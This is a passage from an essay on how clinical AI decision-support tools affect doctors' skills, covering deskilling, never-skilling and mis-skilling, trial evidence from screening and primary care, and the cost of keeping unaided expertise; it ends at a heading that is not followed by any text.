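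A doctor may be unable to say why she agrees with a model even if she has lost no skill. Suppose a model sorts patients with the same diagnosis into two groups, and one group does badly on the standard drug, but nobody knows why. An experienced doctor whose skills have not declined agrees that her patient belongs to that group, and a colleague asks for her reasons. She can point to the model's record, but she may be unable to name findings that favour this group over the other, because nobody has worked out what the two groups are. By the definition given earlier, she cannot say why she agrees.

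To diagnose this kind of failure, Germenis says, examiners would have to check more than whether clinicians can still do a task unaided. They would have to ask clinicians to explain how patients who share a diagnosis fall into different groups when sorted by mechanism, risk or the drug they are likely to need.

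## Skills that trainees may never acquire

The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before the detector arrived, so researchers could compare their work before and after. A doctor who trains with a detector from the start has no earlier record of working without one. If she turns out to be poor at finding growths without it, nobody will know whether the detector kept her from learning the skill or she would have been poor at it anyway.

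Never-skilling means that a trainee fails to acquire a skill because the machine did the work during training. Mis-skilling means learning the machine's errors or biases as if they were sound practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms alongside deskilling. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin warned medical teachers about all three in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 review article in the New England Journal of Medicine.

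A deskilled doctor can recover a lost skill by practising, but a never-skilled doctor has to learn it for the first time, perhaps after her training has ended and while her employer assumes she already has it. A mis-skilled doctor must first unlearn what she learned wrongly. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that unlearning is harder than learning from scratch, and adds that mis-skilling is easy to miss because it looks like learning.

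When trainees have no earlier score, an examiner has to compare them with previous year groups, with trainees at hospitals that lack the machine, or with a fixed standard. Year groups and hospitals differ in many other ways, and a fixed standard helps only if the examiner tests trainees with the machine switched off.

### How trainees learn to diagnose

A student examines a breathless man with swollen ankles and writes "heart failure" before her supervisor arrives. The next day's tests show pneumonia, and the swelling turns out to be a side effect of his blood pressure tablets. Because she wrote down a diagnosis, she finds out that she was wrong, and reviewing the case teaches her how little swollen ankles prove on their own. After fifty more breathless patients, most with common diseases, she will have begun to form the illness scripts that let experienced doctors recognise a disease at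 once. She will also know what ordinary heart failure looks like, which she needs in order to notice a case that doesn't fit.

A machine can take over different parts of this, depending on how the trainee uses it.

| Use of the machine | What the trainee no longer does |
|---|---|
| A language model lists diagnoses before she has thought of any | Commit to a diagnosis and find out whether it was wrong |
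| A detector marks suspicious areas from the start | Search the image and find out what she would have missed |
| Software deals with the simple cases by itself | See many ordinary cases |
| Software writes the clinical note | Choose the findings that matter and put her reasons into words |
| Software checks her answer after she has recorded it | Nothing, and she gets feedback sooner, though it may be wrong |

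In the opinion article *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) argue that trainees who see fewer common cases will fail to develop pattern recognition. A hospital could easily overlook this loss, because each case the software takes away is simple and trainees seem to have little to learn from it.

Of the skills trainees may never acquire, note-writing is the most directly relevant to whether doctors can say why they agree with a machine. Tsim and colleagues relay Preiksaitis's account of a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in an AI-generated note that was "flawless" in structure and detail. This is one anecdote, and residents struggled to explain their notes long before AI. But residents who write their own notes at least have to choose what to put in them.

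Ke and colleagues make the fullest case for never-skilling in a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, reports that they rely on theories of learning and some early findings from outside medicine. According to one theory, "desirable difficulties", people retain what they learn for longer when learning it takes effort. Ke and colleagues also cite the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes useless or distracting once the person knows the subject. Taken alone, that effect suggests that beginners should get more help from machines than experts do. The case for never-skilling therefore depends on whether the machine gives a hint, which leaves the student something to work out, or a finished diagnosis.

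Nan Liu, a member of Ke's team, describes two further risks in Cottingham (2026), *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. Trainees may not learn when to trust a machine's output and when to check it, and they may stop monitoring their own reasoning. Beginners already monitor themselves poorly. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done. Later studies that find overconfidence among students using AI will therefore need a comparison group to show whether AI caused it.

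### Tests of what students remember

The strongest recent experiment on learning with a chatbot involved undergraduates, not medical students. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They let only some of the students use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

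On the first test, the students without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the students without access averaged 50.0%, and the gap was 3.9 points. The first test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question per student. In the second session, the students also wrote an essay without AI, and graders rated the essays of those who had previously had access to AI 0.24 standard deviations higher. The essay result is more interesting here because the students had to analyse how ideas were related and support their argument with evidence, which is closer to giving reasons than choosing an answer is.

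Contractor and Reyes also used the chat logs to see how the students had used the AI. Most users had asked it to explain things, and their gains lasted. Those who had it write the essay for them had lost their advantage in essay quality a week later. That fits the theory of never-skilling well, but the students chose how to use the AI, and weaker or less interested students may have been more likely to hand over the writing. The group that only delegated was also very small. It made up 9% of users, which is about seven people if half of the 211 students had access and 70% of those used it.

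Results from medical schools are weaker. *Enhancing ophthalmology students’ awareness of retinitis pigmentosa* describes a study of 142 medical students learning about an inherited eye disease. Those who reviewed the material with ChatGPT averaged 115 out of 135 on a knowledge test, compared with 111 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the ChatGPT group spent 24 minutes reviewing, while the others spent 43.

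In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 second-year students prepared one case with a version of ChatGPT fitted to their course and another without guidance. Teachers gave clearly higher marks for written work and group discussion on the case prepared with the chatbot. The difference on a later memory test was not statistically significant. A study of 44 students could easily miss a modest gain, but a teacher who judged by the discussion alone might have overestimated how much the chatbot had taught the students.

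None of these experiments suggests that studying with a chatbot makes students remember less. But they do not test the main worry about never-skilling, because a student can know every cause of breathlessness and still be unable to work out which one a patient has.

### Tests of diagnosis without the machine

To test trainees' diagnostic skill, researchers have to give them new cases after training, with the machine off. Most studies that come close to this concern medical images, and their samples are small.

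The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two experiments with medical students. Cheng and colleagues found that students who had trained with AI got better at spotting hip fractures, especially those who had started with low scores. Dao and colleagues found that training with AI gave students no significant advantage in reading chest X-rays. According to the review, the fracture students had practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray students on only 15, and the chest software was less accurate because it had to look for many abnormalities at once.

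*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound scans by suspicion of cancer. After training, the average score was 52 for residents who learned with diagnostic software, 54 for those taught in person by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. With so few residents, the near tie between the software and expert groups means little. Both groups' lead over the residents who studied alone is more convincing, because it is large compared with the spread of scores within each group. The software may have helped by giving the residents something to compare their own readings with, as the Leeds computer did for surgeons.

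A 2024 study of thyroid ultrasound, *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, shows why trainees might not want to learn by studying cases. After 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 cases, their accuracy without AI rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. It rose to 75.8% when they then used AI. The AI therefore added more than the cases had, so a trainee who mainly wants to be accurate right away will use it. The study had no comparison group, so part of the first rise may have come from taking the test a second time.

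Better performance with AI support can be mistaken for learning. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those who could use ChatGPT named the right disease first in 77.5% of cases, and the others in 32.4%. The result shows how well students can diagnose with a language model, but they might have done no better than the others without it the next day. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, some with AI support and some without. The residents made smaller errors with support and agreed with one another more. But the study did not test them without AI after they had used it, so it cannot show whether using AI strengthened or weakened their own skills.

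Tsim and colleagues conclude that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. The worrying findings come from other occupations. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. They also cite Autor and colleagues, who found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This result fits what Ke and colleagues would predict, since the senior lawyers already knew enough to learn from the drafts.

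The medical experiments are also shorter than ordinary training. Students in them work with AI for an hour or a few weeks, often because a teacher has asked them to learn something, whereas a resident on a night shift uses it to get through twelve patients. If never-skilling exists, it probably comes from several years of using AI to get through work, and nobody has yet followed residents for that long and tested them without AI.

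### Learning the machine's mistakes

The evidence for mis-skilling looks stronger at first. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues with 111 students who had not yet begun clinical work. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients with no AI, with correct AI explanations, or with wrong but plausible ones. Correct explanations did not improve accuracy. Students given wrong explanations scored well below those without AI, and tended to be confident whether or not they were right.

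Tsim and colleagues call this direct evidence of mis-skilling. But the students had the explanations while they answered, so the trial shows that wrong advice misled them, as it misled the physicians in the ChatGPT trials described earlier. To show that the students had learned the errors, Teng and colleagues would have had to test them on new cases without the AI and see whether they made the same mistakes.

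The experiment with the imaginary disease comes closer, because the AI's labels left the physicians with a false belief about the drug. They had no earlier knowledge of the disease to protect them, and students are in roughly the same position with a real disease.

An error that trainees share with the software would be hard to find. Suppose the software underdiagnoses heart attacks in women because the doctors whose records trained it did the same. Residents who learn from it will agree with it and with each other, so their supervisor will see consistent, confident judgements. Testing the residents would reveal the error only if the correct answers were based on what happened to patients rather than on what the software or its users thought.

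Supervision might prevent some of this. Ong and colleagues contrast Teng's trial with *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, in which Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior medical students during 12 months of hospital placements. The students used diagnostic AI supervised by senior clinicians. Those who engaged with it more later reported a better understanding of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. However, the students rated themselves, and keener students may both use the tools more and think more highly of their own reasoning.

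### Proposed remedies

Ke and colleagues propose introducing AI in phases. According to Quinn, students would first learn to diagnose and justify their decisions without AI doing the reasoning, though they could use it as a study aid. Once they had shown they could do this, teachers would give them AI-written reports containing errors to find and correct, and have them compare their performance with and without AI. They would use AI on patients only after this, under supervision, and assessors would look at what they contributed beyond the machine's output. Quinn, who adapts the scheme for dentists, adds examinations for each phase, such as a station where candidates must defend accepting or overriding an AI recommendation.

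Abdulnour and colleagues focus on the conversation between trainee and supervisor. *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for medical teachers, outlines their method, DEFT-AI. The supervisor first asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and the questions she put to the AI, to separate her thinking from the machine's. Next, the supervisor asks for evidence on both sides, including whether the trainee read the sources the AI cited. The supervisor also asks where the trainee's reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right, then teaches and gives advice on using AI. *From authoring to editing* applies the same ideas to notes written by software. After a simulated consultation, students look for facts that the software got wrong, left out or invented.

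El Tarhouny and Farghaly suggest regular practice sessions without digital aids, in which trainees are allowed to be slow and make mistakes. *Flight rules for clinical AI* goes further and suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI in patient care until the trainees have basic competence.

Tsim and colleagues object to setting such limits by year of training, because a trainee may be ready for AI on one task but not another. In their example, a second-year student should work out the possible causes of a patient's chest pain without AI, while a senior emergency resident who has seen hundreds of such patients can safely use it. This seems right, and it applies after training too, since an experienced doctor may be a beginner with a rare disease. But a supervisor can enforce "no AI in the first year" more easily than a separate judgement about each trainee and task.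 Those separate judgements would also depend partly on trainees assessing their own ability, which beginners do badly.

Laurah Turner, who runs AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, has taken the opposite approach to Ke and colleagues. Her college uses AI exercises from the first year, with tools that guide students through a task instead of doing it for them. She told Cottingham that nobody had done a proper matched comparison of the competing frameworks. The phased scheme is therefore still a proposal, and DEFT-AI comes from a review article, not a trial comparing trainees who learned with it and trainees who did not.

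In the experiments on recall, the students who studied without AI were in effect doing AI-free practice, and they learned no more than the others and sometimes less. This is a reason not to ban chatbots as study aids, though Ke and colleagues don't propose a ban. It is weak evidence about practising diagnosis without AI. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are a better comparison, though still a distant one.

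Planted errors already work as a test of whether trainees notice mistakes. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. It is unclear whether practice at finding errors makes trainees better at it. The physicians in Pakistan did much worse with faulty advice despite their AI course, although they might have done even worse without the course. An exercise in which every note contains an error also teaches the wrong habit, because students who know there is an error will keep looking until they find something. Examiners should include some correct notes and ask students to use the patient's findings to explain why they judged each note right or wrong.

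### The calculator comparison

Ong and colleagues write that similar fears about pocket calculators in schools proved unfounded, because schools preserved the core skills and gave more attention to higher-order reasoning. That account fits the classroom meta-analyses mentioned earlier, in which calculators improved students' skills. In a blog post, Grover argues that some never-skilling is acceptable in medicine too. He thinks that it is inefficient to insist that people do by hand what a safe, regulated machine can do, and that teachers should decide which skills to drop and which to keep at a basic level for safety.

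Tsim and colleagues report Ke and colleagues' observation that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. This is somewhat oversimplified, because surgeons still switch to an open operation when they meet heavy bleeding or dense scarring. A surgeon who has done few open operations will be least prepared for these more dangerous cases.

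*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* proposes adapting the curriculum to language models. These models are good at matching a patient to a known pattern, so students could spend less time memorising patterns and more time learning how disease works in the body, which would help them judge whether a machine's suggestion makes sense. But on Schmidt and Boshuizen's account, students become experts by condensing their knowledge of physiology into patterns, so those who skipped the patterns might explain a disease well but be slow to recognise it.

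People who think diagnosis is different from arithmetic point out that calculators leave the user to decide what to calculate, whereas generative AI, as *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning* notes, directly produces explanations, predictions and recommendations. A student who pastes in a patient's whole history lets the AI choose which findings matter as well as give the answer. Calculators are also almost never wrong if the user presses the right keys, and someone with basic arithmetic can spot a slip by making a rough estimate. Checking a diagnosis in the same way requires much of the skill that the machine was supposed to replace.

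The comparison with calculators also supports early use of AI less than it seems to. Children generally learn to add and multiply before they rely on a calculator, and Ke and colleagues recommend much the same order. Schools could safely stop teaching laborious work such as finding square roots by hand. The equivalent in medicine is work such as adding up the points in a risk score, which few doctors would miss. But deciding whether a breathless man has heart failure or pneumonia is more like knowing whether to multiply or divide, which children still have to learn.

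## Better outcomes against lost expertise

A clinic that switches its polyp detector off every tenth day may miss a few more growths on those days, in the hope that its doctors will stay good at finding growths without help. The case for doing this has three premises:

1. Decision support improves results for the patients clinicians treat now.
2. Clinicians who use it lose expertise, or never acquire it.
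3. That expertise would protect future patients.

If all three premises are true, it may be worth giving up some of the present benefit. How much depends on the size of each effect, which the premises don't specify. A large loss today would not be justified if the future protection were small, or if the hospital could get the same protection another way with less loss.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Detection without AI fell in the Polish clinics but not measurably in the Norwegian trial, and nobody has followed trainees long enough to know. The calculations below assume that skill fades, to see what would follow.

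### Do patients do better?

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence that clinical decision support improves outcomes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

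Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The detection rates in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

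| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers (82 with AI, 93 without) could be due to chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial's aim was to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met that aim.

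The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so without AI most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Some may be slow-growing tumours that the next round would have caught, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

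AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. That is a large benefit in a country short of breast radiologists, but it also means they get less practice reading scans.

The results in colonoscopy vary more. The meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cited put the benefit at 8.1 percentage points, but Margondai and colleagues cite a pragmatic trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) that found no improvement in detection. Two later trials had results similar to Ladabaum's. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced endoscopists at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without it. A trial of 1,373 people, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, found rates of 54.7% and 53.9%. In both trials, AI helped doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, the flat growths mentioned earlier, though in the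 second trial it did not help those who had done 10,000 or more colonoscopies.

### Language models in real clinics

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice when it detected a problem.

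Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is true only of the adjusted odds. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

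The results were better for the notes than for the outcomes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues had studied an almost identical tool in the same clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Agweyu and colleagues describe the gains as better documentation and adherence to standards, which in turn reduced errors. Korom's team worked mainly for Penda Health and OpenAI, which makes the model.

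A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to distrust ratings based only on written notes. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient independently, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients found little or no improvement.

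The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third. They were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, although the researchers had trained them to treat the advice as possibly wrong. Experts rated the model's advice to the Kenyan officers as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts, but the officers followed it fully in only 20%.

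So the first premise is well supported for breast screening, holds for some endoscopists and remains unproven for language models in primary care. GPT-4o is old, and a newer model might do better. The trade-off between outcomes and expertise is hardest where the tools work best, because a clinic loses little by switching off one that barely helps.

### How much outages matter

Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of cases before a machine arrives and in 90% with it. After a few years their skill has faded, and without the machine they are right in only 74%. If the machine is missing in a share *q* of cases, their average accuracy is

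90(1 − *q*) + 74*q* = 90 − 16*q* per cent.

This stays above 80% as long as *q* is below 10/16, or 62.5%. The machine would have to be unavailable in nearly two-thirds of cases before patients as a whole did worse than if it had never been introduced.

Real outages are much shorter. If the machine is unavailable in 1% of cases, faded skill adds 6 wrong answers per 10,000 patients, because clinicians get 74% of those cases right instead of 80%. Suppose that having clinicians handle one case in ten without the machine is enough to keep them at 80%. This practice would add 100 wrong answers per 10,000 patients. Its benefit during outages would outweigh the added errors only if the machine were unavailable in more than one case in seven.

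Many clinics can also avoid the loss by waiting. A screening colonoscopy can usually be postponed until the detector works again, but an emergency department has to treat a heart attack at once, so its doctors have more reason to maintain their ability to work unaided.

Some patients lose more than the average patient does. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that deskilling could be dangerous during the current transition, because a doctor used to AI may move to an employer that doesn't have it. That doctor's new patients are always treated without AI, at 74% accuracy. Chief Learning Officer's opinion column *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) makes a similar point about surgical robots, which many health systems cannot afford. If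 one hospital trains doctors who depend on its machines, some of the harm falls on hospitals that never benefited from those machines.

### When the machine gets worse

A machine that keeps producing results after its accuracy has dropped is more dangerous than an outage, because during an outage everyone knows that the machine is off. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, told Rosenbluth that something as minor as a change in ceiling lighting can make an AI system's results completely wrong. He asked how he would catch the errors if he had lost the skill.

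Software that performs well on past cases may need adjusting before it is used on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found a larger share of cancers than the first radiologist. The researchers then ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The data had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold, the score above which the software flags a mammogram. With the old threshold, it could have flagged too many women or too few.

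Updates also change a machine, sometimes for the better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program on the same kind of screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. In MASAI, two radiologists read any mammogram with a top score, so an update like this could change which women get a second reader.

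To estimate the harm from such a failure, suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and its machine's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% at the start of July. The clinicians accept the machine's answers whenever it is on. If they notice the fault, they switch the machine off for the rest of the year.

| Clinic | Right answers in a normal year | Right answers in a year with the fault |
|---|---|---|
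| Never had the machine | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Faded skill, nobody notices | 10,800 | 9,600 |
| Faded skill, automatic monitoring finds the fault after a month | 10,800 | 9,800 |
| One case in ten unaided, skill kept, clinicians find the fault after a month | 10,680 | 10,050 |

Even the clinic where nobody notices the fault does no worse over the bad year than if it had never bought the machine, so the case for rejecting the machine is still weak. But the case for keeping skill is much stronger than it was with outages. Compared with never noticing, practising without the machine gives 120 fewer right answers in a normal year and 450 more in a bad one, so it gives more right answers overall if such a fault happens more often than about one year in five. Compared with automatic monitoring, it gives only 250 more in a bad year, and the fault has to happen in about one year in three.

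The last clinic could find the fault by running the machine silently during its 100 unaided cases each month and counting disagreements. If mistakes are unrelated and the questions are yes-or-no, a clinician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with a machine that is right 90% of the time in 26 cases out of 100, and with one that is right 70% of the time in 38. That increase is larger than the normal monthly variation. For a clinician whose accuracy has fallen to 74%, disagreements would rise from about 31 to 40. This smaller increase is still detectable, but it would take roughly 210 cases to stand out as clearly as the skilled clinician's would in 120.

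Even a highly skilled clinician who accepts whatever the machine shows will agree with it as often after a fault as before, so no rise in disagreements will warn of the fault. Forming one's own view is therefore more important for noticing a fault than a few points of accuracy, though accuracy matters more once the machine is off. Because the clinician and the machine share some mistakes, disagreements would in practice increase less than if their mistakes were independent.

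Even if software did the monitoring, as a critic might suggest, someone would still have to read the scans or examine the tissue to find out whether a jump in high scores came from a fault in the machine or from more patients having cancer. Software can compare this week's scores with last month's for every patient without lapses in attention, but many hospitals lack such monitoring. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health who now runs an AI company, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously. He may have an interest in saying so, but if he is right, many hospitals depend on clinicians to notice such changes.

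Hospitals should not count on clinicians to report faults unprompted. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language model assistant at a European university hospital that went from 28 physicians in a pilot to 1,028 users. Users sent less feedback than in the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that routine use reduces voluntary reporting. Users may instead have had less to complain about, but a hospital that relied on complaints could not tell which explanation was right.

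### Other work that needs experts

A machine can be accurate on average but perform poorly on patients unlike those in its training data. It also has only the information that someone has recorded. In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues gave the language model the symptoms that the physicians had noted, instead of those the health workers had noted. Its advice improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. Much of the physicians' contribution seems to have been judgement that better notes could not replace.

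The usefulness of good advice can also depend on the user's skill. WEMU reported on Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed the defect without the tool, but the tool could not have heard the murmur. If she had never learned to recognise one, she might have sent him home even after listening.

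Experts also train their successors. A senior radiologist who can no longer find nodules unaided cannot show a resident how to find them or judge whether the resident has learned. This loss would be slow and hard to reverse, because once everyone who had the skill has retired, a hospital would have to rebuild it from textbooks and recordings. It would also affect developers, who train and test many systems on images that specialists have labelled.

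Finally, medicine needs people who notice what nobody has described yet. In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young men. The men turned out to be among the first recognised cases of AIDS. The doctors knew the usual causes of that pneumonia well enough to see that these patients had none of them. A model trained on earlier records could not have diagnosed AIDS, although it might have flagged the cases as unusual. Future systems may become good at recognising new diseases, but until someone has shown that they are, it would be risky to let clinicians lose that ability.

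None of these tasks requires every clinician to keep every skill. A few experts can label images, investigate suspicious changes in a machine's output and teach. But unusual patients may turn up anywhere, and whoever sees them first has to know enough to ask for help.

### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Wachter told Rosenbluth that the big question about deskilling would be whether it matters. New technology has often made old skills obsolete without harming anyone. Most doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs the way doctors did in the eighteenth century, before the stethoscope, but patients are no worse off.

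*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives a more recent example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. He used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology can handle many of those complications, and surgeons no longer need to open the abdomen. His account is too tidy, because surgeons do still sometimes have to, as noted earlier. It also leaves out the patients who had complications in the intervening years, when the old skill was fading and the technology could not yet replace it. Wachter's warning about the transition concerns these patients.

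Ahmad thinks AI differs from these older tools because it needs human supervision for as long as doctors use it. Developers train an algorithm at one point in time, and its behaviour can change as the world changes. A stethoscope works the same on a new population, and a doctor can usually tell when it is broken. This distinction seems right, but it is mainly a reason to preserve the skills a doctor needs to judge the machine's output. It gives little reason to preserve skills that a hospital can check in other ways.

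Some writers expect the need for supervision to disappear as well. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a JAMA viewpoint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, Neal Khosla, who runs the AI health company Curai, and the investor Vinod Khosla. They predict that in the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone will probably give better care than physicians with or without AI. One of their reasons is that using AI threatens physicians' skills. Two of the writers have money at stake, and hospitals could act to prevent some of this deskilling. Their main reason is harder to dismiss. In the example of a thousand cases, a careful clinician's review began to do harm once the machine was right 95% of the time. If machines reach and maintain that accuracy across medicine, bedside expertise will protect fewer patients and will be useful mainly for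 checking that the machines are still that accurate.

The framework that gives the TechTarget article its title, from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, takes a middle position. It is not meant to preserve every task physicians do today, but it keeps clinical judgement among their responsibilities. It leaves open which skills doctors need to retain, a question Eric Poon of Duke Health raised in Tanner's article. The reasons above suggest keeping a skill if its absence would let a machine's error reach a patient unnoticed, or if a patient who needed it could not wait for someone who still has it.

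### Ways to keep skill, and what they cost

Pilots still practise landing by hand, and the Chief Learning Officer column recommends that surgeons who use robots keep practising by hand too. But a manual landing in good weather adds little risk for passengers, while a doctor who works without a useful detector is more likely to miss a growth.

With the invented figures of 90% and 80%, the main options compare as follows.

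| Policy | Cost to patients | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Every clinician handles one case in ten without the machine | 10 right answers per 1,000 patients | Everyone's skill, if this is enough practice |
| Clinicians record their own answer, then see the machine's | No accuracy, but longer waits if staff are short | The same, plus a record of disagreements |
| A reserve of 5% of clinicians works unaided half the time | 2.5 right answers per 1,000 patients | A few experts who can check the machine and teach |
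| Simulator practice | None directly, but it takes clinicians' time | Whatever the simulator reproduces well |
| Regular tests of unaided performance | None directly, but they take clinicians' time | No skill by themselves, but they show who needs practice |

The number of diagnoses missed because of scheduled unaided sessions would vary widely between tools. If a polyp detector raises detection by 8.1 points, doing one colonoscopy in ten without it means that, in about 8 of every 1,000 patients, doctors will find no adenoma when they would have found at least one with the detector. If the trials that found no benefit are right, the figure is below 1. In breast screening, MASAI's detection rates suggest that returning one mammogram in ten to standard reading would miss roughly one more cancer for every 7,000 women screened, and it would also require more radiologists.

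The patients harmed when doctors work without the machine to keep up their skills are not those who benefit, and they might reasonably object. Teaching hospitals already ask something similar of patients when a trainee operates under supervision, though they can limit the harm by choosing suitable cases and having a senior surgeon present. A clinic could likewise have doctors work unaided on cases where the machine helps least, but they would then get less practice on the difficult ones.

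With still images, clinicians can avoid most of the problem by recording their own answer before seeing the software's. A radiologist can read a scan, commit to an answer and then switch on the software, so the patient benefits from both readings. An endoscopist can't easily do this, because she would have to go back over bowel she had already inspected, which takes longer and may prolong sedation.

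Fewer patients go without the machine when only a reserve of clinicians practises unaided. But the reserve cannot be in every clinic at night, and the other clinicians have to recognise when to call them. A hospital would also have to choose people who want the job, since they would be slower than their colleagues and less accurate on ordinary cases.

Testing is useful because clinicians may not notice their own decline. Wachter doubts that individual doctors would, even when the loss is obvious in data from thousands of procedures. Tests of individuals have the same limit, since an examiner would need about 370 cases to reliably detect a fall in one clinician's score from 80% to 74%. Ten clinicians could do 37 cases each, which would show whether the group had declined but not who had. A hospital could then give the whole group more practice, which is fairer than singling out a doctor who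 had one bad week.

Nobody knows how much unaided practice it takes to keep a skill. One case in ten is a guess, and the Polish doctors' detection fell even though they were working without AI in nearly half of their cases. If their problem was attention rather than lost skill, more sessions without the detector might not have helped. Agweyu and colleagues call for research on which designs encourage critical thinking and which lead to deskilling.

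### What hospitals do now

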